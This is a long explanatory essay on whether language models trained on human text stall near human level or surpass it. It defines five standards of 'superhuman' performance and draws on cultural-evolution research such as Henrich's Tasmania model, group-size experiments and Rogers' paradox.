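# Whether AI Trained on Human Culture Stalls Near Human Level or Passes It

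## Learning from human culture, and what counts as human level

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin their training by learning to predict human-written text. One might expect such a model to learn roughly what people know and then run short of things to learn. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) asked whether these systems will level off at human performance or surpass it, and remarked that he had found little discussion of the question.

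In its simplest form, the question is whether a system that learned by copying people can become better than people. That wording is too simple, because copying is only part of how companies now train their models, and "better than people" has at least five meanings. A model can be better than people in some of these senses but not in others.

### How a language model learns

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to encode a good deal of knowledge, because the next word of a chemistry textbook is hard to predict without some chemistry. Pretraining is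 the main example of imitation training, in which the model scores well by matching what a person wrote, whether or not the person was right.

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question helpfully. So developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, often instructions paired with good responses written by paid workers. Cunningham still counts this as imitation, with extra weight on one group of people. He suspects that paid workers who are not experts may pull the model away from experts' niche knowledge.

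In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole attempts, something scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from human ratings or from a second model trained to predict them. The model then learns to produce what people approve of, which can differ from what they would have written, so Cunningham does not call the result purely imitative. The score can also come from a verifier, which is anything that checks an answer without having it in advance, such as a proof checker or a software test. An attempt that passes is rewarded even if no human has ever written anything like it.

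According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, training relied mainly on prediction from 2018 to 2023. Between GPT-1 and GPT-4, OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of about a million. After that, developers began adding large amounts of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still depends on the pretraining before it. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reported that for a coding model the company Cursor built from the open model Kimi K2.5, better prediction after further pretraining led to better performance after reinforcement learning.

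The leading developers' documents describe the same mixture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its models are taught to reason through reinforcement learning, and that in the process they learn to try different strategies and notice their mistakes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) lists web documents, code and media for pretraining, and instruction data, reinforcement learning data and human preferences for later stages. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) includes the prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning in its description of the training text.

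Even the text used in the first stage of training is no longer all written by humans. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists synthetic data, generated by other models, alongside material from the internet. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a total of more than 10 trillion tokens of text, some of which came from the company's earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It does not split the total between human and synthetic text. The synthetic part is also hard to classify as human or not, because the older models that wrote it had learned partly from people and partly by trial and error. "Trained on human culture" therefore fairly describes only the start of these models' training.

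### What one kayak takes

Cultural evolution, the study of how knowledge and customs change as people pass them on, has terms that distinguish copying from finding out. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes a case that illustrates the difference. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated people of northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered that kayaks existed and would have benefited greatly from them, but for about forty years nobody managed to make one. Around 1862 a party of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived, and the Polar Inuit took up the kayak again at once. Around 1900 they were still building broad kayaks of the Baffin Island type, but over the next half century the design returned to the slimmer West Greenland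 form.

Learning from the visitors how to build a kayak is social learning, which means learning from what others do, say or make. Individual learning is finding something out by one's own trial, observation or reasoning, as when a builder shaves the hull a little narrower and finds that it runs faster. The kayak itself is an example of cumulative culture, which is knowledge and skill built up over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. The forty years without boats are decent evidence that no individual could have invented the kayak, because these were capable people with a strong motive and a clear memory of the finished product.

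Some researchers use a looser definition of cumulative culture. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) reviewed the definitions in use and found four requirements common to them: someone changes a behaviour, usually through individual learning; others pick up the change through social learning; performance improves; and the cycle repeats. Homing pigeons meet all four. In one experiment, a bird learned a route home and then flew it with a novice. The researchers then repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird in the pair with a new novice. After five generations, the routes were shorter than those of birds flying alone or in unchanging pairs. But one pigeon might have found such a route alone, so it doesn't meet the stricter definition that the kayak does.

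*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines social learning to include learning from other people's products, and describes language models as models of human culture. On that definition, imitation training is social learning on an enormous scale. Reinforcement learning against a verifier is the closest thing in AI training to individual learning. The parallel is loose in places, since Inuit apprentices did not learn boatbuilding by predicting the next word of a description, but it lets us apply findings about human culture to AI. In 2023, Brinkmann and colleagues called it a matter of debate whether machines could produce relevant content beyond the boundaries of human culture.

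### Better than which people?

Cunningham distinguishes four standards for "superhuman" performance on a set of questions with numerical answers. Each requires the computer's average squared error, E[(a − c)²], to be no larger than some human error, but the human error used differs between standards. Here a is the correct answer to a question, c is the computer's answer, hᵢ is the answer of person i out of m people, and E is the average over the questions.

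| Standard | The computer must do at least as well as | E[(a − c)²] must be at most |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average person: score everyone, then average the errors | (1/m) Σᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] |
| Medium | the averaged answer: pool everyone's answers, then score the result | E[(a − (1/m) Σᵢ hᵢ)²] |
| Strong | the best single person over all the questions | minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] |
| Super-strong | the best person on each question, chosen afresh every time | E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²] |

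The weak standard is the easiest to meet, because pooling answers lets people's mistakes cancel and because the best person is never worse than the average one. Cunningham points out that the medium and strong standards have no fixed order, since a crowd's average sometimes beats its best member and sometimes does not. The super-strong standard implies the strong one but not the medium one. For example, if the truth is 100 and two people guess 90 and 110, the pooled answer is exactly right while each guess is off by 10.

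The differences are easier to see in an example where three villagers (a fisher, a beekeeper and a mason) and a model each estimate three numbers.

| | Depth of the harbour (m) | Hives on the hill | Age of the bridge (years) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 20 | 30 | 90 | |
| Fisher | 20 | 36 | 96 | 24 |
| Beekeeper | 26 | 30 | 81 | 39 |
| Mason | 11 | 27 | 90 | 30 |
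| The three answers pooled | 19 | 31 | 89 | 1 |
| Model | 22 | 28 | 92 | 4 |

The average person has an error of 31, and the best person, the fisher, has an error of 24. The model's error is 4, so it is superhuman by the weak and strong standards. It fails the medium standard because the pooled answers have an error of 1. It also fails the super-strong standard because, on every question, somebody in the village knows the exact answer.

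Suppose the model's answers and the size of every human mistake stay the same, but all the mistakes are overestimates. The beekeeper now says 99 for the bridge, and the mason says 29 for the harbour and 33 for the hives. Each villager is as accurate as before, but the pooled answers are now 25, 33 and 95, with an error of nearly 20, so the model passes the medium standard. Whether the model counts as better than the crowd therefore depends on the directions of the villagers' errors, even when their sizes stay the same.

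Cunningham thinks a model can easily pass the first three standards through imitation, which smooths out individual noise and combines different people's expertise. Passing the fourth requires more than that, and he proposes several mechanisms that might make it possible.

### The frontier as a fifth standard

Under all four standards, people answer alone, and any pooling of their answers is done arithmetically afterwards. People seldom do serious work that way. If the village wanted to know whether dredging the harbour would undermine the bridge, the fisher would know the currents and the mason would know how deep the piers go, but neither could answer alone. Averaging their guesses would not help much, but they might settle the question by talking for an afternoon. The three could also improve on their earlier estimates by measuring the water's depth with a sounding line and looking up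 the bridge in the parish records.

This gives a fifth standard, the human frontier, which is the best that people working together with their tools and records currently know or can do in a field. In the notation above, a computer meets this standard if its error is no larger than E[(a − g)²], where g is the group's joint answer. This standard is so far above the others because of cumulative culture. In the 1840s Sir John Franklin's expedition became trapped in the ice off King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. It had a large library and three years of food, but every man died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for nearly a millennium. Boyd and colleagues contrast Franklin's expedition with that of Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters on the island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dogs, and he and his crew survived. The "human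 level" of Arctic survival was much higher for a people with its stock of techniques than for a clever sailor on his own.

The frontier of human culture also moves. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2026) treats a culture as an interdependent repertoire of techniques, artefacts, norms and knowledge, and lets the problems a society faces change along with it. In the paper's simulations, sustained growth was rare and most societies ran out of resources. Where growth occurred, the number of problems grew along with the number of solutions. A fixed list of questions therefore measures the frontier only as it was when the list was written.

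AI can also change the human level. Brinkmann and colleagues describe how professional play in the board game Go barely improved from 1950 to 2016, then improved suddenly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Human players adopted some of the program's moves and developed new ones. This creates a problem for the fifth standard, because if "people with their tools" includes people using the newest AI, AI can never pass them. A usable comparison has to exclude the system under test and whatever people have learned from it.

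### How people talk past each other about a plateau

People usually say "human level" without specifying which of these standards they mean. Cunningham cites a set of competition mathematics problems on which a computer science doctoral student who did not much like mathematics scored about 40%, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The best model in 2023 scored 84%, which could have been described as either above or below human level.

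Forecasting has the same problem. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), "superforecaster-level" can refer to top individual forecasters or to the combined predictions of a group of them. Those are roughly the strong and medium standards, and a system could reach one well before the other.

Proposals for measuring general AI differ even more. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI", artificial general intelligence, for systems at roughly the level of the median human, and reserves "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for systems that outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything. These are the best groups that could hypothetically be recruited from all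 of humanity and coordinated well, so the bar is higher than anything people have achieved so far. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an expert survey from the early 2010s, asked about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. That standard falls between strong and super-strong, since a machine would have to beat the best chemist at chemistry and the best lawyer at law, though not on every question. The median respondent gave this a 10% chance within two years of human-level machine intelligence and a 75% chance within thirty.

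Other papers question whether human level is a good measure. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) objects to a single standard of human capability and prefers profiles across many abilities. It notes that "human level" would be easier for AI to reach if the human sample covered all ages and states of health, including babies. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes that AI should aim to adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they cannot. It regards benchmarks anchored to human scores as a distraction.

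Suppose a model comes to answer every question as well as the best living specialist, and afterwards improves only as fast as human science does. Two people could agree on every measurement of this model and still disagree about whether AI had passed humans or stalled at human level, because one compares it with the average person, or even the best single person, and the other with the frontier of human knowledge. The slowdown prediction uses the frontier, which is the fifth standard. It is that AI trained on human culture advances fast up to the frontier and slowly after it, because beyond that point there is no more ready-made human knowledge to absorb. A model that beats most doctors or most programmers doesn't refute this prediction, since fast progress up to the frontier would produce such a model.

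Some tests cannot show whether a model has passed human level. Cunningham observes that many benchmarks take human labels as the correct answers. If the people labelling photographs mistake a fox for a dog, a model that correctly identifies the fox is marked wrong, and its score levels off near the level of human agreement however accurate it is. He suggests taking new photographs of things whose identity is already known, or blurring old ones, so that the answer key does not depend on what a person can make out in the picture.

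## How population size and copying accuracy set the pace of cumulative culture

Human knowledge grows unevenly and sometimes shrinks. The Polar Inuit lost the knowledge of how to build kayaks because of an epidemic. In Tasmania, useful skills seem to have disappeared over thousands of years without any such disaster, and an attempt to explain this loss led to the best-known mathematical model of cumulative culture.

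People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea covered the land bridge and cut them off. Henrich (2004) reports in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

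Archaeological finds suggest that the Tasmanians once had some of the missing technology. Bone tools appear in Tasmanian sites at least 18,000 years old. Seven thousand years ago, people at Rocky Cape left behind one bone tool for every three stone ones. By 4,000 years ago the ratio was one to fifteen, and about 3,500 years ago bone tools disappeared from the record. Fish bones disappeared at around the same time, although Henrich notes a rival view that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Meanwhile, stone tools became somewhat finer.

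### Henrich's model of skill loss

Henrich assumes that the Tasmanians were as able as anyone else, and asks what isolation alone would do. In his model, N people make barbed spears, and each has a skill score. In every generation, all the learners try to copy the most skilled spear-maker.

Most learners fall short of the teacher they copy. A learner's most likely score is the teacher's score minus an amount α (alpha), which is large for skills that are hard to work out by watching. Learners' scores scatter around this value because they make different mistakes, try different things and have different luck. The width of the scatter is β (beta). A few learners end up better than the person they copied, and the next generation copies the best of them.

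Henrich draws the learners' scores from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high scores. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak, so the average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the teacher. The teacher, however, was well above average to begin with. Among N people whose scores scatter in this way, the best one stands about β ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. Putting the two together, the average skill changes in each generation by

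Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is what copying loses. The second is what the group gains by having many people to choose from and copying only the best. Skill holds steady when the two balance, which happens at a critical population of

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

A skill with an α/β ratio of 7 needs exp(6.423), or about 616, learners. A ratio of 8 needs about 1,670. Each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7.

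Henrich applies this to Tasmania using an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants at European contact. He leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives about 1,000 learners, or 800 without the oldest fifth. He illustrates the effect of isolation with a fall from a hypothetical 4,000 learners to 1,000. The table shows the change in average skill per generation, in units of β.

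| α/β ratio of the skill | Learners needed | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 | Change with 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.5 | +2.3 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| 8 | 1,670 | +0.9 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.5 | −1.7 |

When the pool of learners shrinks, a skill with a ratio of 7 keeps improving, but more slowly, while a skill with a ratio of 8 starts to decay. The same isolation could therefore have left the Tasmanians with better stone tools and no bone ones, which a general decline in ability would not explain. The model also explains why a lost skill might stay lost: a gifted individual can reinvent it, but if the pool is too small, copying errors will degrade it again.

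Taken literally, the equation implies that a skill below its threshold declines forever. Henrich supposes instead that people settle for simpler tools with a lower ratio, such as one-piece spears rather than barbed ones.

Each generation's change depends on the logarithm of the population size N, so doubling the population adds only 0.69β. Reducing α by β has the same effect as multiplying the population by 2.7. For a hard skill, a modest improvement in teaching can therefore help more than a large increase in the number of learners.

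Inconsistent copying, which β measures, helps progress because it produces some lucky improvements for the next generation to pick up. If all learners made the same mistakes, there would be no such improvements. With α and β both at zero, copying would be perfect, and the skill would persist without improving.

N counts the people who can learn from one another rather than everyone in the population, so trade and travel can raise it without population growth. Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich later named this idea in *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016). They compare a society's connected learners to one large brain, whose rate of innovation depends on how many people each learner can draw on, how accurately they learn and how much they vary. These correspond roughly to N, α and β. On this view, a society can be more inventive than its neighbours without having cleverer people.

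Henrich argues against the obvious rival explanation for Tasmania, that people gave up tools not worth making in their climate, by comparing the Tasmanians with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. The Fuegians lived in a colder maritime climate and also depended on seals, shellfish and birds, but they had bows, barbed fishing spears, seal nets and sewn clothing, and had kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 islanders off the tropical north coast of Australia, had little contact with the mainland, and their food-getting tools were as simple as the Tasmanians'. These comparisons are decent evidence against climate as the cause but weaker evidence for the model, since two isolated peoples make a very small sample.

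### Accurate copying against inventiveness

Henrich's model tracks one skill at a time. In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated a whole culture to compare the effect of accurate copying with that of different kinds of inventiveness. Transmission fidelity is how accurately a skill or idea is passed from one learner to the next.

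The simulated culture is a list of traits, such as tools or techniques. It starts with two of ten basic traits that somebody could invent from scratch. Then 5,000 events follow, each of one of four kinds:

- Invention adds another of the ten basic traits.
- Combination joins two existing traits to make a new one.
- Modification makes a new version of an existing trait, which may be better or worse.
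- Loss removes a trait, with less useful traits more likely to go.

The four probabilities add up to 1. Lewis and Laland varied them in steps of 0.1, with losses making up between 20% and 70% of events, which gives 56 combinations. They simulated ten cultures for each.

Lewis and Laland's simulations don't model individuals or copying, so a lower rate of trait loss represents more accurate copying. They justify this with earlier work by Magnus Enquist and colleagues, in which a trait's expected lifetime rose exponentially with copying accuracy. A small gain in accuracy can therefore make a trait last much longer, which leaves more time for someone to improve it or combine it with something else.

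Lewis and Laland gave each culture a score that combined the number, complexity and usefulness of its traits. The loss rate alone explained 75% of the variation in this score. The rate of combination explained 30%, the rate of modification about 10%, and the rate of invention had no significant effect. Culture accumulated only when losses made up no more than half of all events, and the score jumped when the loss rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

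That threshold is partly a matter of arithmetic. If more than half of all events are losses, the culture loses traits faster than it gains them, and nothing can build up. At a loss rate of 0.4, there are about 3,000 chances to add a trait and 2,000 losses. The ranking has a similar problem. The four probabilities must add up to 1, so a culture with fewer losses automatically has more creative events. Lewis and Laland checked for this with further simulations that varied each rate independently. Loss still mattered most, but modification now had a larger effect than combination, so the importance of loss is a firmer result than the order of the creative processes.

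Even with the loss rate held at 0.4, the kind of creativity made a large difference. When 30% of events were inventions, 10% combinations and 20% modifications, the number of traits levelled off below 80. With 10% inventions, 20% combinations and 30% modifications, it grew exponentially, assuming that a culture with more traits also has more events in a given time. This is probably because invention can supply only ten basic traits. Once a culture has them all, only combination and modification can add more. Together they make up 30% of events in the first case, which is less than the 40% that are losses, and 50% in the second.

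The model also assumes that no inventor produces a complex, highly useful device from nothing. Lewis and Laland acknowledge this, and reply that historians of technology have found little evidence of such inventors. Winters and Charbonneau object more broadly to models that leave out the problems a society is trying to solve. In such models, a culture grows without limit once additions outpace losses, even if nobody has a use for the additions. In reality, a society may do better by simplifying its tools.

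*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* also found a threshold, using a quite different simulation in which brain size and reliance on social learning evolve together. When most of the population started out as social learners, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity exceeded 85%. When most started out learning on their own, which is more plausible for early humans, fidelity had to be close to 100%. The paper warns that these figures may be too high because its assumptions deliberately put social learning at a disadvantage.

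Learners can copy a skill with high fidelity without copying every movement. Truskanov and Prat argue in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world* that precise imitation works best in a world that never changes. If one builder's wood is harder than another's, repeating the same strokes will produce a different boat. Learners who observe the goal and then practise until they reach it may pass on the skill more reliably. In Henrich's terms, this practice is one way to reduce α.

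Experiments with people support the link between copying accuracy and cumulative culture. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, chains of participants who pass on artefacts such as paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets are more likely to improve them when they can use teaching or language. Participants don't need to understand why an improvement works if they copy the successful versions.

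### Testing group size in the laboratory

In laboratory experiments, unlike in archaeology, researchers can set the size of a group and watch what happens. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment based on a computer game. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, 366 male college students played 15 rounds in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They were first shown how to make a simple virtual arrowhead and a virtual fishing net, which was harder to make but earned a larger reward. Between rounds they could see how well the others in their group had done and choose whom to learn from. In larger groups, both tools were less likely to deteriorate and more likely to improve, and the group was more likely to keep making both.

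Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had performed worse. The argument depended on how many groups had stopped making nets by the end. A group of 16 has eight times as many chances as a pair to include a net-maker, so it should keep the net more often even if its members learn no better. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a lone player would have had an 80% chance of ending up with only arrowheads. If players act independently, the chance that a whole group has given up nets is 0.8 raised to the power of the group size, which gives the expected numbers below.

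| Group size | Number of groups | Groups expected to have given up nets | Groups that had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 9.6 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 8 | 12 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.3 | 1 |

Larger groups kept the net more often, by about as much as chance would predict, and none of the differences from that prediction is statistically significant. Derex regards this as support for the theory, since having more people to draw on is the main way group size is supposed to help. But the result doesn't show whether people in larger groups became better at making nets. The share of players making nets rose somewhat with group size, though not significantly.

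In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), Muthukrishna and colleagues varied the number of teachers each learner had. In their first experiment, beginners learned to use image-editing software from either one or five members of the previous "generation" of participants. Over ten generations, those with five teachers became steadily better, while those with one did not improve. A second experiment started with trained experts in knot-tying, and the skill declined faster among learners with one teacher than among those with five, much as Henrich's model predicts. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found a similar advantage for larger groups among 80 people solving jigsaw puzzles.

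The clearest contrary result came from Nicolas Fay and colleagues in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019). They had 543 people make paper aeroplanes after seeing those of one, two or four people from the previous generation. People who saw more planes had access to better ones, but they did not benefit. Flight distances improved over the generations only when each person saw one predecessor's plane, and that improvement was about the same as for people who practised alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that people who saw several planes at once may have had too much to remember, and so became worse at copying the best one.

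A larger group is an advantage only if learners can find the best example in it and have the time and memory to learn from it. Henrich's model assumes they can, because every learner identifies the best person without effort. The time and effort that searching and learning take also have large consequences.

Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, count five experiments by four research groups that found a benefit from larger groups, but note that most of these do not quite test Henrich's model, in which each learner copies one person. In most of the experiments, people could see several others and combine what they had learned, and some of the benefit surely came from that. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the benefit of larger groups than for Henrich's explanation of it.

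A network of learners also needs some members who have an idea of what is worth trying, but Henrich treats improvements as luck, and Lewis and Laland's simulated culture combines traits at random. Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, asked 1,243 people to make new tools by combining items such as stones and branches, either alone or in groups whose members could learn from one another. Some people saw pictures of the items, while others saw abstract symbols and so could not use what they already knew about stones and branches. The people with symbols did no better than chance, even in groups.

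### Why more contact is not always better

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Derex and Robert Boyd tested whether groups make more progress when all their members are in contact. They compared groups of the same size, some in which everyone could learn from everyone else and some split into subgroups with limited contact. Players could progress by refining a solution step by step along one of several paths, or by combining solutions from different paths.

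When someone in a fully connected group did well, the others copied that person at once, so everyone was soon on the same path with nothing different to combine. Partly connected groups kept several paths going for longer and developed complex solutions that the fully connected groups never reached.

Connection therefore protects skills from loss, because there are more people to learn each one from, but it also makes people more alike. Derex and Mesoudi report that in models with both effects, culture accumulates fastest at intermediate levels of contact. They are cautious about applying this to real skills, because players in the laboratory can usually see exactly how another player's solution works. Learning to make a good bow takes repeated demonstrations and a lot of practice, so an occasional visitor may not be enough to pass on the skill. They suggest that dense networks may suit skills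 that are hard to learn, and sparse ones may suit ideas that are easy to pick up and check.

### Population size in real societies

The best-known field test comes from the Pacific. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Boyd compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island societies. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Islands suit this test because the sea limits contact, so a head count is closer to the number of people who learn from one another. The number of tools rose much more slowly than population, since Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only between five and six times as many kinds of tool.

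*Population Size and Cultural Evolution* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the same pattern among 40 farming and herding societies. Larger populations tended to have more tools, and more complex ones, even after accounting for the risk that food supplies would fail. This risk is the main rival explanation, since people who would go hungry after a failed hunt have good reason to make more specialised tools.

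Mark Collard also co-wrote *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016). It reviewed the eight studies they found that had tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Only two, the one from Oceania and another on small-scale food producers, supported the hypothesis. Vaesen and colleagues doubted even these, because neither had controlled for specialisation. Larger societies tend to have specialists, such as blacksmiths, who have more time to practise difficult skills. Specialisation might therefore produce more complex tools while reducing the number of people who learn each skill.

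In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues disputed the count of six unfavourable studies. They say three used the same or very similar data and one contained no test, which would leave about three independent negative results against two positive ones. They also object that these studies used census populations. Many of the societies were in close contact with their neighbours, so far more people shared knowledge than belonged to any one group.

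This objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. If every negative result might be due to a poor measure of contact, positive results based on similar measures deserve some suspicion too. The positive results come mainly from farmers, herders and islanders, and the negative ones mainly from hunter-gatherers. The existing data are not enough to tell whether hunter-gatherers' wide networks hide a real effect or whether population size matters less for them than the risk of going hungry.

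Vaesen and colleagues also doubt the model's assumption that learners in small societies copy the most skilled person, because many field studies report that children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where people learn only from parents, or always copy the most common behaviour, the link between population size and skill disappears.

Henrich had already considered a mixture of the two. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the equation becomes

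Δz = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Change is slower, but the critical population stays the same unless p is zero. The equation generously assumes that children match their parents on average. The result therefore depends on whether people in small societies ever learn from experts outside the family, and there is good evidence that they do. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, people said they had learned most skills from a parent, but boys and young men also learned from great elephant hunters. Henrich and colleagues, who have the stronger argument on this point, cite similar two-stage learning in Siberia, Borneo, Fiji and elsewhere.

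Vaesen and colleagues argue that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians had woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which all look harder to make. If isolation wears away the most difficult skills first, it is strange that the Tasmanians lost bone points but kept baskets. Vaesen and colleagues describe the boats as seaworthy canoes, while Henrich describes some as crude rafts that women sometimes had to swim beside and pull.

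Henrich and colleagues left the details of Tasmania for a separate paper, but they note that a bone tool should be judged together with what people made with it. Some Tasmanian bone tools may have been used to sew warm clothing, a more demanding craft than sharpening a bone. That is plausible, but nobody has measured α and β for sewing or sharpening. The critical populations in the table above follow from assumed ratios, so they cannot show that 800 or 1,000 learners were too few to maintain any particular Tasmanian craft.

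At least one study has estimated α and β for a real craft. Henrich and colleagues describe Adrian Bell's study of women in Tonga who were learning a sophisticated weaving technique. The women's skills followed a Gumbel distribution, as Henrich had assumed, and Bell's estimates implied that the technique could decay if the teachers were not skilled enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact and were reconstructing it from a tattered specimen in a museum.

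There is good evidence that accurate copying lets knowledge build up, and that a group can lose a difficult skill when there are too few people to learn it from. In most of the experiments, larger groups also do better, provided that learners can recognise good examples and learn from them. Researchers still dispute how much of the difference between real societies comes from population size, especially for hunter-gatherers, and the famous example of Tasmania is weaker than often assumed. For AI, the important factors will be how many systems can learn from one another, how much knowledge they lose in the process, how much their attempts differ, and how closely they are connected.

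## Why copying alone stops adding knowledge

In Henrich's population model, learners who copy the best spear-maker start from a higher level than they could reach alone. But more copying does not always increase what a population knows. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers 1988) describes a case in which copying spreads because it benefits each individual who does it, yet the population ends up no better off than if nobody had ever copied.

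### The fishing village

The arithmetic Rogers applied to an imaginary animal called the snerdwump also works for a fishing village. Suppose there are two fishing grounds, and in any generation all the fish are at one of them. People catch 20 fish a day at the right ground and none at the wrong one, so guessing brings in 10 on average. Searchers always find the right ground, but the time they spend looking reduces their catch to 16. Copiers spend no time looking and go wherever a randomly chosen member of the previous generation went. Between generations there is a 20% chance of a storm, after which the fish are equally likely to be at either ground.

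The first copier does well. Everyone in the previous generation was a searcher, and there is an 80% chance that no storm has come since, so the copier catches 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 fish on average. As copying spreads, though, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. If a fraction p of the village copies, the chance that a copier's information goes back exactly t generations to a searcher is p^(t−1) × (1 − p). The chance that no storm has come in that time is 0.8^t. Adding up over every possible t gives an average catch of

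10 + 10 × 0.8(1 − p) / (1 − 0.8p)

| Share of the village that copies | Searcher's catch | Copier's catch | Village average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 25% | 16 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 50% | 16 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| 62.5% | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 75% | 16 | 15 | 15.3 |
| Everybody | – | 10 | 10 |

Rogers assumes that natural selection favours whichever way of learning yields the larger catch. Copying therefore spreads until 62.5% of the village copies and the average catch is 16, the same as when everyone searched. The average was slightly higher with fewer copiers, but that can't last, because any searcher could then catch more by copying.

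At this equilibrium the villagers also know less than they used to. Everyone went to the right ground when everyone searched, but now a fifth of the copiers, or one in eight of all villagers, go to the wrong one. The loss in their catch exactly offsets the benefit of the time that copiers save. Boyd and colleagues call this kind of copying free riding, and compare it to cheating on a test, where you do as well as the person you copy from without studying.

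The result became known as Rogers' paradox, because culture has obviously helped humans. Rogers concluded that his model must be missing something that makes culture useful, and he listed four candidates. In the model, successful individuals are no more likely than others to be copied, useful behaviours are no more likely than others to be passed on, nobody improves what they copy, and nobody chooses how to learn based on the quality of the available information.

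Some other additions to the model don't remove the paradox. According to *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, it remains when the model includes people of different ages. Ehn and Laland (2012), in *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning*, also found it in a model where people can improve a technology step by step, as long as each person only copies or only investigates.

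### Copying first and investigating when it fails

The copiers in the village keep going to a fishing ground where they catch nothing. A more sensible learner would copy first, then search for another ground if the copied one failed. Ehn and Laland credit this idea to Boyd and Richerson (1996). *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) named the strategy and analysed it in a version of Rogers' model in which both copying and investigating can go wrong.

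If everyone in the village learned this way, the previous generation would always have ended up at the right ground. A copier's information would still be right 90% of the time, because half of all storms leave the fish where they were. The other 10% of the time, the copier would notice the empty net, search, and catch 16. The average catch would be 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 16 = 19.6, well above the average of 16 in a village where everyone searches.

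Enquist and colleagues found that critical social learning always beats pure copying and usually beats pure individual learning. Once it is common, neither replaces it unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very fast, or copying takes much more effort than investigating. In a textbook simulation, *Rogers paradox a solution*, critical learners took over almost all of a population that started as individual learners.

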